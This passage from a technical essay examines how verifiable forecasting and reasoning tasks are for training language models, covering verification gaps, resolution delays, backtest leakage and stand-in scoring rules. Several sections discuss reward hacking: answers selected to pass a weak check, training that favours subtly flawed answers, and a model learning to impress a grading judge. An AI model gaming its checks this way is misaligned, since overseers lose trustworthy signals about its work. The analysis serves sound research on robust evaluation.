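| Factual questions | 72 billion | 41.5% | −0.05 to 0.3 points |
| 4 × 4 sudoku | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 4 × 4 sudoku | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A program with a list of accepted answers can check the factual questions using very little compute, yet the models gained almost nothing by checking their own answers. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same knowledge to recognize a correct fact as to produce it. Sudoku is a standard example of a task that is easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models benefited, probably because applying the rules requires reasoning that the smaller ones lacked. These models date from 2024 and were limited to 512 tokens per response, and current models would presumably do better.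 Even so, the gap depends on both the model and the task, so it can't serve as a measure of the task alone.

Training models on the answers they had selected made them more accurate, but the improvement soon levelled off, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. After training, the models were more likely to produce at least one correct answer in a few samples, but less likely to do so in many samples. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognize rare correct answers and so learned to stop producing them.

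Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) later used the same name for a different quantity in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. They define the gap as how often at least one sampled answer is right, minus how often the selected answer is right. A better verifier makes this gap smaller but Song and colleagues' gap larger.

The Weaver system combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. It estimates how much to trust each one mainly from the agreement among their verdicts, so it needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

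| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| The model's own verification | 66.9% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver gained 19.3 points over the first answer, which corresponds to Song and colleagues' measure. It fell 4.2 points short of the possible gain, which is the gap by the later definition. The model's own verification did slightly worse than taking the first answer.

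Weaver needed a lot of computation to reach its accuracy. On difficult science questions, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 35.35 units of computation per question for the full system and 1.01 for a version that replaces the 33 verifiers with one small model trained to imitate them. They also report a 99.97% saving from the small model, although the two totals differ by only 97%. The figures are roughly consistent if both totals include writing the answers, which would take about one unit. Checking would then take about 34 times as much computation as writing the answers with the full system, and about 0.006 times as much with the small verifier.

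The small verifier kept about 98% of the full system's performance. The developers had to run all 33 verifiers to create its training data, but this was a one-time computation, and checking each new answer then took little compute. The evidence on these science questions is thin because the test used only about 40 questions, a fifth of a 198-question benchmark. It also doesn't show how the small verifier would handle answers written to exploit its weaknesses.

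### When answers are selected to pass

A cost ratio measured on ordinary answers can be far too low for answers that someone has selected to pass the check. Suppose a one-minute review accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one except a convincing kind, which makes up 1% of a model's answers. If half the answers are right, the review is 99% accurate, and 98% of the answers it accepts are right. On a harder problem, the model might produce no right answers but still produce convincing wrong ones 1% of the time. If someone keeps generating answers until one passes, there is a 63% chance that one will pass within 100 attempts, and any answer that passes will be wrong even though the review still takes a minute.

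Song and colleagues saw milder forms of this. When a model compared its own answers in a knockout tournament, each round generally improved accuracy less than the last, because the verifier was more likely to wrongly favor the answers that survived. A fixed verifier also helped stronger models less than weaker ones, because stronger models' errors are harder to detect. Checking to the same accuracy can therefore become more expensive as a model improves, even if its answers become cheaper to produce.

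Whether checking is easier than producing also depends on who chooses the cases. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. This is rarely a problem for people who delegate programming, because they can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. Checking then stays easy as long as the difficult cases look difficult. This approach fails when a program seems certain to stop but contains a hidden flaw, and training a model to pass a check can favour such answers.

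Asking for evidence along with the answer can make checking easier. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors can be extremely hard. If the producer also supplies the factors, the check is quick. Similarly, a theorem is quick to check if it comes with a proof written in Lean. A reviewer can also refuse any answer whose evidence is too hard to follow.

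Evidence of this kind is harder to supply for a claim that something is absent. A reviewer can usually confirm a security flaw once someone points it out, but confirming that a program has no flaws means ruling out every input an attacker might try. One proposal is to have other AI systems search for flaws, so that people only need to confirm what they find. This makes each flaw easier to confirm, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a flaw. People may also misjudge a technical dispute even after hearing both sides, as juries sometimes do. Supporters of the proposal cite the scarcity of clear examples of flaws that remain hard to confirm after an explanation, but this is weak evidence because people would mostly fail to recognize such flaws.

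Developers can get a more realistic cost ratio by measuring it on answers that have already passed the usual check, preferably answers from late in training. They can review a random sample of these answers much more thoroughly and record the cost of finding the remaining errors. The result is still a lower bound if the thorough reviewers miss some of the same kinds of errors as the usual check.

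## How long the truth takes to arrive and how often it arrives at all

A developer can pay for a more thorough review of a proof, but has to wait to learn next year's inflation. For questions that require waiting, resolution delay measures how long it takes for the true answer to become known, and resolved fraction measures the share of questions whose answers are known by a given time.

### The resolution curve

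Both measurements come from a single curve, which gives the share of items resolved within each length of time. The curve's height at 90 days is the 90-day resolved fraction, and the point where it reaches 50% is the median delay. An average delay would hide the curve's shape, because many outcomes often arrive quickly while the rest take much longer. For example, in a public dataset of purchases made after ad clicks, over 58.7% came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022).

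The curve is harder to draw while some items are still open. Suppose a developer asked 100 questions 60 days ago and another 100 questions 30 days ago. In their first 30 days, 44 of the older questions and 36 of the newer ones resolved. Another 28 of the older ones resolved in the next 30 days. In total, 108 of the 200 questions have resolved, or 54%, but this underestimates the fraction that resolve within 60 days because half of the questions have had only 30 days. Using the older questions alone gives 72% but leaves out the newer questions' results from the first 30 days.

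The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics, uses both batches. It calculates the share of items that stay open through each interval, counting only items that the developer has observed for that long, and multiplies these shares:

S(t) = (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × …

Here n_i is the number of items open at the start of interval i, and d_i is the number that resolve during it. In the example, 80 of 200 questions resolved in the first 30 days and 28 of the 56 remaining older questions resolved in the next 30. The share still open is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the 60-day resolved fraction is 70%. (The full method uses a separate interval for every moment at which something resolves.)

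The estimate assumes that the newer questions will resolve at the same rate as the older ones. If the developer has started asking about more distant events, 70% will be too high. The data also don't cover what happens after 60 days.

### Late, annulled and unresolvable questions

Some open questions are late, and someone will eventually publish the answer. Organisers annul others, for example because the agreed data source has stopped publishing. Others, such as whether a patient who took a drug would have recovered without it, can never be resolved because nobody can observe the answer. Waiting resolves only the late questions. As it does, the curve levels off, and the remaining gap below 100% is the share of questions that will never have an answer, plus any that are very late.

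Annulled questions can distort the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Suppose organisers annul 10 of 100 questions on day one and the other 90 resolve on day ten. If the developer treats the annulled questions as having dropped out of observation, the estimated share resolved by day ten is 100%, because all 90 remaining questions resolve, but the correct figure is 90%. The developer should keep annulled questions in the total and record them as having ended without an answer.

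In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. An expert forecaster later checked a random 100 of them and annulled three, one because a government shutdown had stopped the collection of data and two because the permitted sources didn't publish the required figures. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%, and compare it with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

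The interval includes 8%, so the AI-written questions may be no better than the human ones. Filters had also kept only about a tenth of 14,073 drafts, selecting partly for questions that were easy to resolve. Unfiltered questions would probably be annulled more often.

An automatic resolver may fail to detect that a question has no answer. The one in this study annulled 5 of the 1,499 questions, or 0.3%, while a rate of 3.9% would imply about 58. If a developer had used the questions for training, about 50 of them would have produced rewards based on a meaningless outcome. In the expert's sample, the resolver missed two of the three annulments and got two other answers wrong. It had particular trouble confirming that an obscure event had not happened, such as names being added to a sanctions list. A person took an average of 13 minutes to check a question carefully, so checking the whole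 set would take about 325 hours.

Even a published outcome can be wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Polymarket, where people bet real money on events, has repeatedly settled questions mistakenly or controversially. They give no overall rate.

### What a delay costs in training

The first three rows of the table show how slow training would be if the developer waited for the outcomes of each batch of questions before updating the model and asking it the next batch. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run had 10,400 steps.

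| | One-day delay | 90-day delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per year, if each waits for its own outcomes | 365 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Time for 160 updates | 160 days | 39 years | 320 years |
| Time for 10,400 updates | 28 years | about 2,600 years | 20,800 years |
| Age of the answers in updates, if a new batch starts daily | 1 | 90 | 730 |
| Questions awaiting an outcome, at 500 a day | 500 | 45,000 | 365,000 |

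The developer can avoid most of this waiting by starting a new batch every day. After the initial delay, outcomes arrive daily and the model receives 365 updates a year, however long each outcome takes. But the model is then learning from answers that an earlier version wrote. With a 90-day delay, it has changed about 90 times since writing them.

Staleness can make learning ineffective or unstable, because the algorithm adjusts the probabilities of answers that the current model might no longer give. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) tested how much staleness GRPO can tolerate on mathematics problems. Developers typically make about four updates with each batch of answers before generating a new one, but Tian and colleagues made 1,024. The algorithm normally ignores tokens whose probability has changed by more than about 20% since the model wrote them. With so many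 updates, this rule discarded a growing share of the data, and accuracy levelled off early. When the researchers loosened the rule, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

They traced the collapse to low-scoring answers that the current model would almost never write. Once they excluded these, training on stale answers matched or beat standard training for four of five models. However, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. A 90-day delay with daily updates would therefore probably cause problems under ordinary settings, and a two-year delay might work only with special precautions.

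Forecasting might also tolerate less staleness than mathematics, because a two-year-old forecast rests on two-year-old news, while an algebra problem stays as useful as when it was new. Tian and colleagues also generated fresh answers after every 1,024 updates, so each stage began with new ones. With a two-year delay, the answers would always be at least about 730 updates old.

A long delay also postpones the discovery of mistakes. If a badly worded template makes the outcomes meaningless, a developer who asks 500 questions a day and waits two years for each outcome could ask 365,000 questions before the first outcome revealed the problem.

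### A theoretical result on delayed feedback

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how much a delay can increase the regret of a learner that makes one prediction at a time. Regret is the total reward of the best fixed strategy minus the learner's total reward. This increase depends on how the outcomes arise.

If outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a given delay adds at most a fixed amount to the total regret. Suppose a learner chooses once a day between two forecasting methods, one of which earns 0.1 less per forecast on average. While it waits for outcomes, it may keep using the worse method. With a 90-day delay, at most 90 outcomes are missing at any time, so the delay adds at most 90 × 0.1 = 9 to the total regret. With a two-year delay, it adds at most 73. These limits don't grow with the number of forecasts, so the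 average added regret per forecast shrinks towards zero.

If outcomes can follow any pattern, including one designed to mislead the learner, the limit on regret is multiplied instead. To handle a delay of d steps, Joulani and colleagues run d + 1 copies of an ordinary learner, and each copy waits for its own outcome before predicting again. Each copy therefore learns from only a small part of the data. If the regret without delay is at most √n after n predictions, the limit becomes

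(d + 1) × √(n / (d + 1)) = √((d + 1)n)

For one prediction a day, a one-day delay raises the limit to 1.4 times the original, a 90-day delay to 9.5 times and a two-year delay to 27 times.

In both cases, the effect of delay depends on the largest number of outcomes missing at once, rather than the number of days. A developer who asks more questions per day therefore has more outcomes missing, but also more data to learn from. The results can't be used to predict how much slower a language model will learn, because they concern general learning problems and simply compare the learner with fixed strategies. The more favourable result also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, which is often false for forecasting questions.

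### Training on tomorrow's events

The live environment *FutureWorld* keeps the delay to about one day. Each day, it collects about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and keeps 500, balanced across subjects. A typical question asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. At 20:00, the model makes four attempts at each question and must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores every search, result and forecast. At 20:30 the next day, a program looks up the outcomes, adds the rewards to the stored attempts and uses them to update the model with GRPO.

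The developers trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They then tested the original models and each day's versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days. The Brier score, which is the average of (p − z)² and is lower for better forecasts, fell. Calibration, which is how closely the forecast probabilities match how often the events happen, improved. The models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions.

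These results show that a model can learn from rewards that arrive a day late. They are weaker evidence that it learned to reason better about the future. An answer without a valid probability earned −1, the lowest possible reward, so some of the gain could come from learning the format. The models could also search prediction markets and may have learned to copy their odds.

Over five days, the system could not retrieve an outcome on schedule for an average of 35.65% of questions. It discarded these, which amounted to about 178 of the 500 questions each day, along with the model's 713 attempts at them. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and for others the source hadn't yet published the result. Annulment rates elsewhere are about 4% to 8%, so most of the missing outcomes were probably late. The developers acknowledge that a later lookup might have recovered some of them. For a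 separate benchmark, they wait two days instead of one so that more questions resolve.

### Training on the past

Backtesting also avoids the delay, because a model forecasts events whose outcomes are already known, using only information from before they happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used 5,120 past events to train Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They used news articles published before a cutoff date to generate questions about what would happen in the following days or weeks. A separate language model with access to later news determined the outcomes, and the researchers dropped any question it couldn't resolve with high confidence.

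The model made four forecasts per event, each update used 32 events, and the run took 160 updates. Waiting 90 days for each batch to resolve would have made the run take 39 years. On 293 Metaculus questions that the model had not trained on, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the original model was barely better. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

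All four researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating this kind of training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released the model and training data, so others can check the scores.

The main risk is leakage, where information from after the cutoff date reaches the model. The model can then earn a high reward by repeating a known outcome, and training would reinforce recall instead of forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues show that search engines can leak this information. When they limited a search to before October 2024, it returned a page about that October's Nobel Peace Prize because the page carried an earlier date. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 mostly returned pages about US politics. Some of these pages did predate 2020, but the search engine ranked them highly because of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

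A model can also know about events after its stated training cutoff, so Paleka and colleagues treat its release date as the only strict limit. Turtel and colleagues' test questions start in February 2025, but Qwen3-32B came out in late April, so some of the questions don't meet this standard. The additional training may also have leaked information. The last training forecasts were dated January 30, and some were about events several weeks ahead, so the model may have learned February's news before being tested on it. The original model could also have remembered events from before its release, but it couldn't have learned them from the training questions.

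Even a weak memory of the outcome can greatly improve a forecaster's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as a shift from the forecast that would have been made without it towards the actual outcome. If the forecast without leakage was 40% for an event that happened, its squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to 100% makes it 70%, which cuts the squared error by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09.

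Researchers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. It appeared to find leaks in four of five leading models on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. The models did better on questions closer to the cutoff because their training data covered more of the relevant recent conditions. A better check compares the model with another whose training data ends before the test period, provided the two models' information goes out of date in a similar way. Another looks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs for five models that the simple comparison had flagged. Backtests can therefore be useful, but a developer needs a clean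 reference of this kind to trust them.

Newer systems let the model search for its own evidence during a backtest, which makes it more important to filter out later information. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model this way on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, using several layers of filters. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%. *AlphaBet* (2026) gets more rewards from each past event by asking for forecasts at several dates before it resolved. Ten forecasts of one event provide much less evidence than forecasts of ten unrelated events, though, because their rewards all depend on the same outcome.

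### Why early outcomes are a biased sample

Training only on resolved questions can teach a model the wrong probabilities even without leakage. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 questions on January 1, each about whether something will happen by December 31. A question resolves as yes as soon as the event happens, but it can't resolve as no until the year is over. If 30% of the events happen, spread evenly over the year, the results look like this:

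| Months since asking | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Yes share of resolved questions | Yes share if open questions count as no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 0 | 100% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 150 | 0 | 100% | 15% |
| 9 | 225 | 0 | 100% | 22.5% |
| 12 | 300 | 700 | 30% | 30% |

After six months, every resolved question is a yes. Under a squared-error reward, a model that always says 100% would score 0, the maximum, on these questions, while one that correctly says 30% would score −0.49. Over the full set, the first model would average −0.70 and the second −0.21. A developer who trained on the early outcomes would reward the worse forecaster. Counting open questions as no creates the opposite bias, because half of the events that will happen haven't happened yet.

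The bias is smaller but still considerable when questions start at different times. Suppose the developer asks 100 such questions a month for 18 months. The 600 questions from the first six months have all reached their deadlines, and 180 resolved yes and 420 resolved no. Of the 1,200 newer questions, 180 have resolved yes and none have resolved no. Among all resolved questions, 46% are yes, although the true rate is still 30%.

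Some questions can resolve as no sooner than they can resolve as yes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. It resolved as no in 2022, but it could not have resolved as yes until 2026. If a backtest in 2025 uses only resolved questions and includes this one, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting.

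The simplest remedy is to use only questions whose original deadlines have passed, including those that resolved early. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to its test questions. Applying it to training data too would prevent the bias in the table, but the developer would have to wait a full year before using any of the data. To shorten the wait, a developer could ask each month whether the event will happen by the end of that month, but the model would get less practice at forecasting a year ahead.

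A developer who can't wait that long can estimate how many open questions will eventually resolve as yes. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, did this for purchases that follow an ad. One model estimates the probability p that a purchase will ever happen, and another estimates how long it will take if it does. If s is the share of eventual purchases that take longer than the time elapsed so far, the probability that an open case will still become a yes is

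q = ps / (1 − p + ps)

In the example with 1,000 questions, p is 0.3 and s is 0.5 after six months, so q is 0.15/0.85, or about 17.6%. At that rate, about 150 of the 850 open questions should resolve yes. Adding the 150 yeses already known gives the correct total of 300.

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the delays. Chapelle assumed that they follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a purchase in the next hour stays the same however long it has been since the click. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, argue that real delays often don't follow this pattern, and they learn the shape from the data instead. That still requires enough old cases. After six months, 150 yeses out of 1,000 questions could mean that 30% of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year, or that 15% will happen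 and all of them already have. The developer can tell which is true only from questions followed for longer, and only if the delays haven't changed since. Developers without such a history can give open questions a stand-in score, for example by grading the research behind each forecast.

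## Scoring answers before the outcome is known

A stand-in score lets training continue while questions are still open. The score can come from a later crowd forecast, other forecasters' answers, an early but unreliable report of the outcome, or short-term results that correlate with long-term ones. Each source relies on assumptions that developers can test only on questions that have already resolved.

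### A later crowd forecast

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests AI forecasting and takes many of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people keep revising their estimates until a question resolves. While a question is open, the benchmark scores a forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's estimate on the previous day. Once the question resolves, it scores the forecast against the real outcome instead.

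The paper's justification is that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. A little algebra shows when the method works. Suppose that events to which the crowd gives a probability c happen a share c of the time, whatever the model has forecast. A forecast of p then has an expected squared error of

(p − c)² + c(1 − c)

Since c(1 − c) is the same for every forecast, ranking forecasts by their distance from the crowd's gives the same order as ranking them by their expected score against the outcome. The condition fails when the model's forecast reflects information that the crowd lacks. Close to resolution, public news has usually settled most of the question, so there is little information left for the crowd to miss. Long before resolution, the crowd's forecast may have hardly changed since the model answered, in which case the score mostly measures agreement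 with the crowd.

For example, suppose the crowd gives an event a 40% probability. One model finds evidence the crowd overlooked and correctly estimates 70%, while another copies the crowd. Just before the deadline, news comes out that moves the crowd's estimate to 95% in 72% of such cases and to 5% in the rest. The table gives average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Standard for scoring | Model that says 70% | Model that copies 40% |
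|---|---|---|
| The next day's crowd, still at 40% | 0.09 | 0 |
| The crowd just before the deadline | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| The outcome | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The late crowd gives the better model the same lead of 0.09 as the outcome does, while the next day's crowd favours the copier.

In some of the benchmark's tests, models could copy the crowd because they received its estimate from the day the organisers created the question set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average error on market questions was 0.107 with these estimates and 0.133 without them. Some of that improvement may reflect better information, and some may come from comparing the model with a crowd whose earlier estimate it had seen.

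The benchmark's later scoring system adjusts for each question's difficulty, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, explains that the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Copying that price therefore earns no advantage. On 57 resolved market questions, the adjusted score of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, was 0.017 better than a copier's. This system rewards forecasts that are more accurate than the crowd's, but it can't score them until the outcomes are known.

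### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts on questions that can never resolve, such as how many deaths a rejected policy would have prevented. The method divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to be careful and honest, their best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the true answer.

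Rewarding people for agreeing can also keep them giving a lazy answer. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the careful modelling, and everyone expects such modelling to lead to the same number.

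Forecasters might also leave out evidence that they think the other group lacks. The proposed remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to proper scoring against the outcome, reciprocal scoring or no scoring. Under a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, honest forecasts earn the best expected score. The two scored groups competed for the same prizes. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's average. Lower is better.

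| What the error measures | No scoring | Reciprocal scoring | Proper scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimates only | −0.34 | −0.52 | −0.53 |
| Estimates of five percentiles | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.61 |

Reciprocal scoring improved middle estimates almost as much as proper scoring did, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). It produced about two thirds of proper scoring's improvement on the five percentiles, which also capture how uncertain people were, and that difference was significant (p = 0.03).

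The experiment was an easier test than the method's name suggests. Participants in the reciprocal condition had to predict a panel of superforecasters, not a group like themselves, as Lehmann (2025) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. The researchers scored that panel against real outcomes. The result therefore shows that people work honestly to predict a reliable panel, but it does not show that two groups would do so if they had only each other to match.

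Karger and colleagues' second study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, with and without each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams' rankings of the policies by how many lives they would save in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. This correlation is good evidence that the method produces consistent answers, but weaker evidence that the answers are right. Nobody could observe the policies' effects, but total deaths in 2020 turned out to be nearly 379,000, compared with the forecasters' median prediction of 280,000. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

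*ForecastBench* can eventually replace its crowd estimates with outcomes, but this correction may not be available for reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, where an error shared by both groups could go unnoticed for decades. The risk would be especially high with two copies of the same language model, because they could agree just because they have the same tendencies.

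### Correcting an unreliable report

A developer may have an early report of the outcome that is usually correct, such as a language model's reading of the first news stories. Suppose the report is negative for 20% of the events that happen and positive for 10% of those that don't. If an event has a true probability of 80%, the report will be positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66%. A squared-error reward based directly on the report would therefore train a model to predict 66% rather than 80%.

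Surrogate scoring rules, which Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, introduced, remove this bias. Let R(p, 1) be the reward for a forecast p if the event happens and R(p, 0) the reward if it doesn't. The report misses a share e_1 of real events and wrongly announces a share e_0 of events that don't happen. The corrected rewards are:

Report says yes: [(1 − e_0)R(p, 1) − e_1R(p, 0)] / (1 − e_0 − e_1)

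Report says no: [(1 − e_1)R(p, 0) − e_0R(p, 1)] / (1 − e_0 − e_1)

Under a squared-error reward with the error rates above, an 80% forecast earns a corrected reward of 0.131 when the report is yes and −0.726 when it is no. If the event happened, the report is yes 80% of the time, so the average reward is 0.8 × 0.131 − 0.2 × 0.726, or about −0.04. If it didn't happen, the average is 0.1 × 0.131 − 0.9 × 0.726, or about −0.64. Both averages match the rewards the forecast would have earned if scored against the true outcome.

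The correction makes individual rewards noisier. The divisor, 1 − e_0 − e_1, is Youden's J, the share of real events that the report records minus the share of non-events that it wrongly records as events. In this example, J is 0.7. For an event with a true probability of 80%, a developer would need nearly three times as many forecasts to measure the average reward as precisely as with real outcomes. If the report were wrong 45% of the time for both events and non-events, J would be 0.1 and the developer would need about 156 times as many.

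Developers can measure the error rates on resolved questions. If no questions have resolved, Liu and Chen use a randomly chosen forecaster's answer as the report and estimate its error rates from agreement. They count how often one forecaster says yes, how often two forecasters both say yes, and how often three all say yes. These frequencies determine the two error rates and the share of events that happen, as long as the developer knows whether yes or no is more often true. Otherwise, the developer couldn't distinguish honest answers from answers that everyone had reversed.

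The calculation assumes that forecasters make independent errors, with the same error rates on every question. When people share a misconception, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. On questions about US state capitals, the estimated error rates were close to the real ones. But on a set of general-knowledge questions, the real error rates were 49% and 45% (J = 0.06), while the estimates were 35% and 31% (J = 0.34). A developer relying on those estimates would have thought the answers were fairly informative when they were nearly worthless.

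Liu and Chen also applied the method to more than 1,000 participants in a geopolitical forecasting competition, and its scores closely followed their real scores. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), Wang, Liu and Chen tested whether surrogate scoring and four related methods could identify good forecasters in 14 datasets before any question resolved. About 60% of the people whom all five methods placed in the top 30% belonged there, twice the rate expected by chance.

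Averaging only the forecasters with the best surrogate scores gave a mean Brier score of 0.225, compared with 0.290 for averaging everyone. (This version of the Brier score is twice the squared error, so always answering 50% gives 0.5.) On one set of questions about art prices, however, selecting forecasters this way worsened the score from 0.473 to 0.522. The method seems to identify skilled forecasters in most crowds, but a developer can't tell from the forecasts alone which crowds it will fail in.

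*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project within a US government programme to rate the credibility of 3,000 social and behavioural science papers. The organisers planned to check only a small fraction of the papers, with about 250 replications, and surrogate scoring allowed the researchers to reward forecasts about the rest.

Checking a random sample of items can make a substitute unnecessary. Lehmann notes that proper scoring still encourages honesty when there is only a chance that anyone will check the answer. A developer who can check only 5% of answers could therefore train on a random 5%, which gives fewer rewards but no bias from a substitute. This doesn't help if the outcomes won't be known for years.

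### Short-term results in economics and medicine

Economists face similar delays when they study programmes meant to improve people's lives for decades. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several short-term outcomes to predict the long-term one. They fit the model to data on people whose long-term outcomes are known, then apply it to everyone in a newer experiment and compare the predicted outcomes of the treated and untreated groups.

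Suppose in older data, people with a job after 18 months work 70% of the next nine years, and people without one work 30%. If a training programme raises employment at 18 months from 40% to 50%, the predicted long-term gain is 0.1 × 40, or 4 percentage points. This prediction assumes that the programme affects later employment only through the short-term outcomes in the index, and that the old relationship still holds. If the programme places people in temporary jobs that soon end, the prediction is too high.

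Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training experiment in California. They needed only employment data from the first six quarters to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. The programme aimed to get people into work, so early employment was a natural intermediate step.

Medical researchers call such short-term measures surrogate endpoints. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats had responded to a drug, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died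 over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they reduced irregular heartbeats, the surrogate endpoint.

### Testing a substitute

To test a substitute, a developer can take questions whose deadlines have passed and score each answer twice, once using the substitute as it stood early on and once using the outcome. The two scores should correlate strongly among answers to the same question, which are also the answers GRPO compares. Pooling different questions can inflate the correlation, because answers to easy questions tend to score well on both even if the substitute doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Single outcomes are noisy, so the developer needs to average over many questions.

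The correlation must also hold once answers are optimized for the substitute. Irregular heartbeats predicted death until doctors started suppressing them with drugs. Lehmann describes a similar failure in an experiment that paid players according to how their reports compared with one another's. Over repeated rounds, the players learned to coordinate on untruthful answers that paid more, and ended up less truthful than people paid a flat fee. The game made coordination unusually easy, but reinforcement learning also gives a model many rounds to discover which answers score well.

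A developer can run a version of this test without any training by having the model answer each old question 16 times and keeping the answer that the substitute scores highest. If the substitute works, the chosen answers should also score better on the outcomes than randomly chosen ones. The developer can then repeat this with 64 or 256 answers. If the substitute score keeps rising while the outcome score stalls or falls, overoptimization has begun. A short training run on the substitute, followed by a test on real outcomes, is more demanding because training can find answers that the original model would almost never give.

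The risk is greater when the substitute depends on what the model writes. A model can copy a crowd's estimate but usually can't change it by writing more persuasively, whereas it can learn to impress a judge that grades the research behind a forecast. The judge's error rates then change during training, and a surrogate scoring rule that uses the old rates no longer removes the bias. The developer can measure the rates again once earlier questions have outcomes, but only on answers that an earlier version of the model wrote.

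## Combining the measurements for one task

The five indices for a task are an agreement coefficient, a gap between two groups of judges, a cost ratio, a number of days and a percentage. Combining them into a single number would make it easier to rank tasks by how verifiable they are.

### A ceiling from information theory

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes such a number. Let X be the prompt and Y the target output. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the prompt, and the mutual information I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. The reliability ceiling is the share removed:

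R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Suppose a task has four equally likely outputs, so H(Y) is 2 bits. If the prompt rules out two of them, it removes 1 bit of uncertainty, so R* is 0.5. Majumdar proves that a model's answer can't carry more information about the target than the prompt does, however large the model is.

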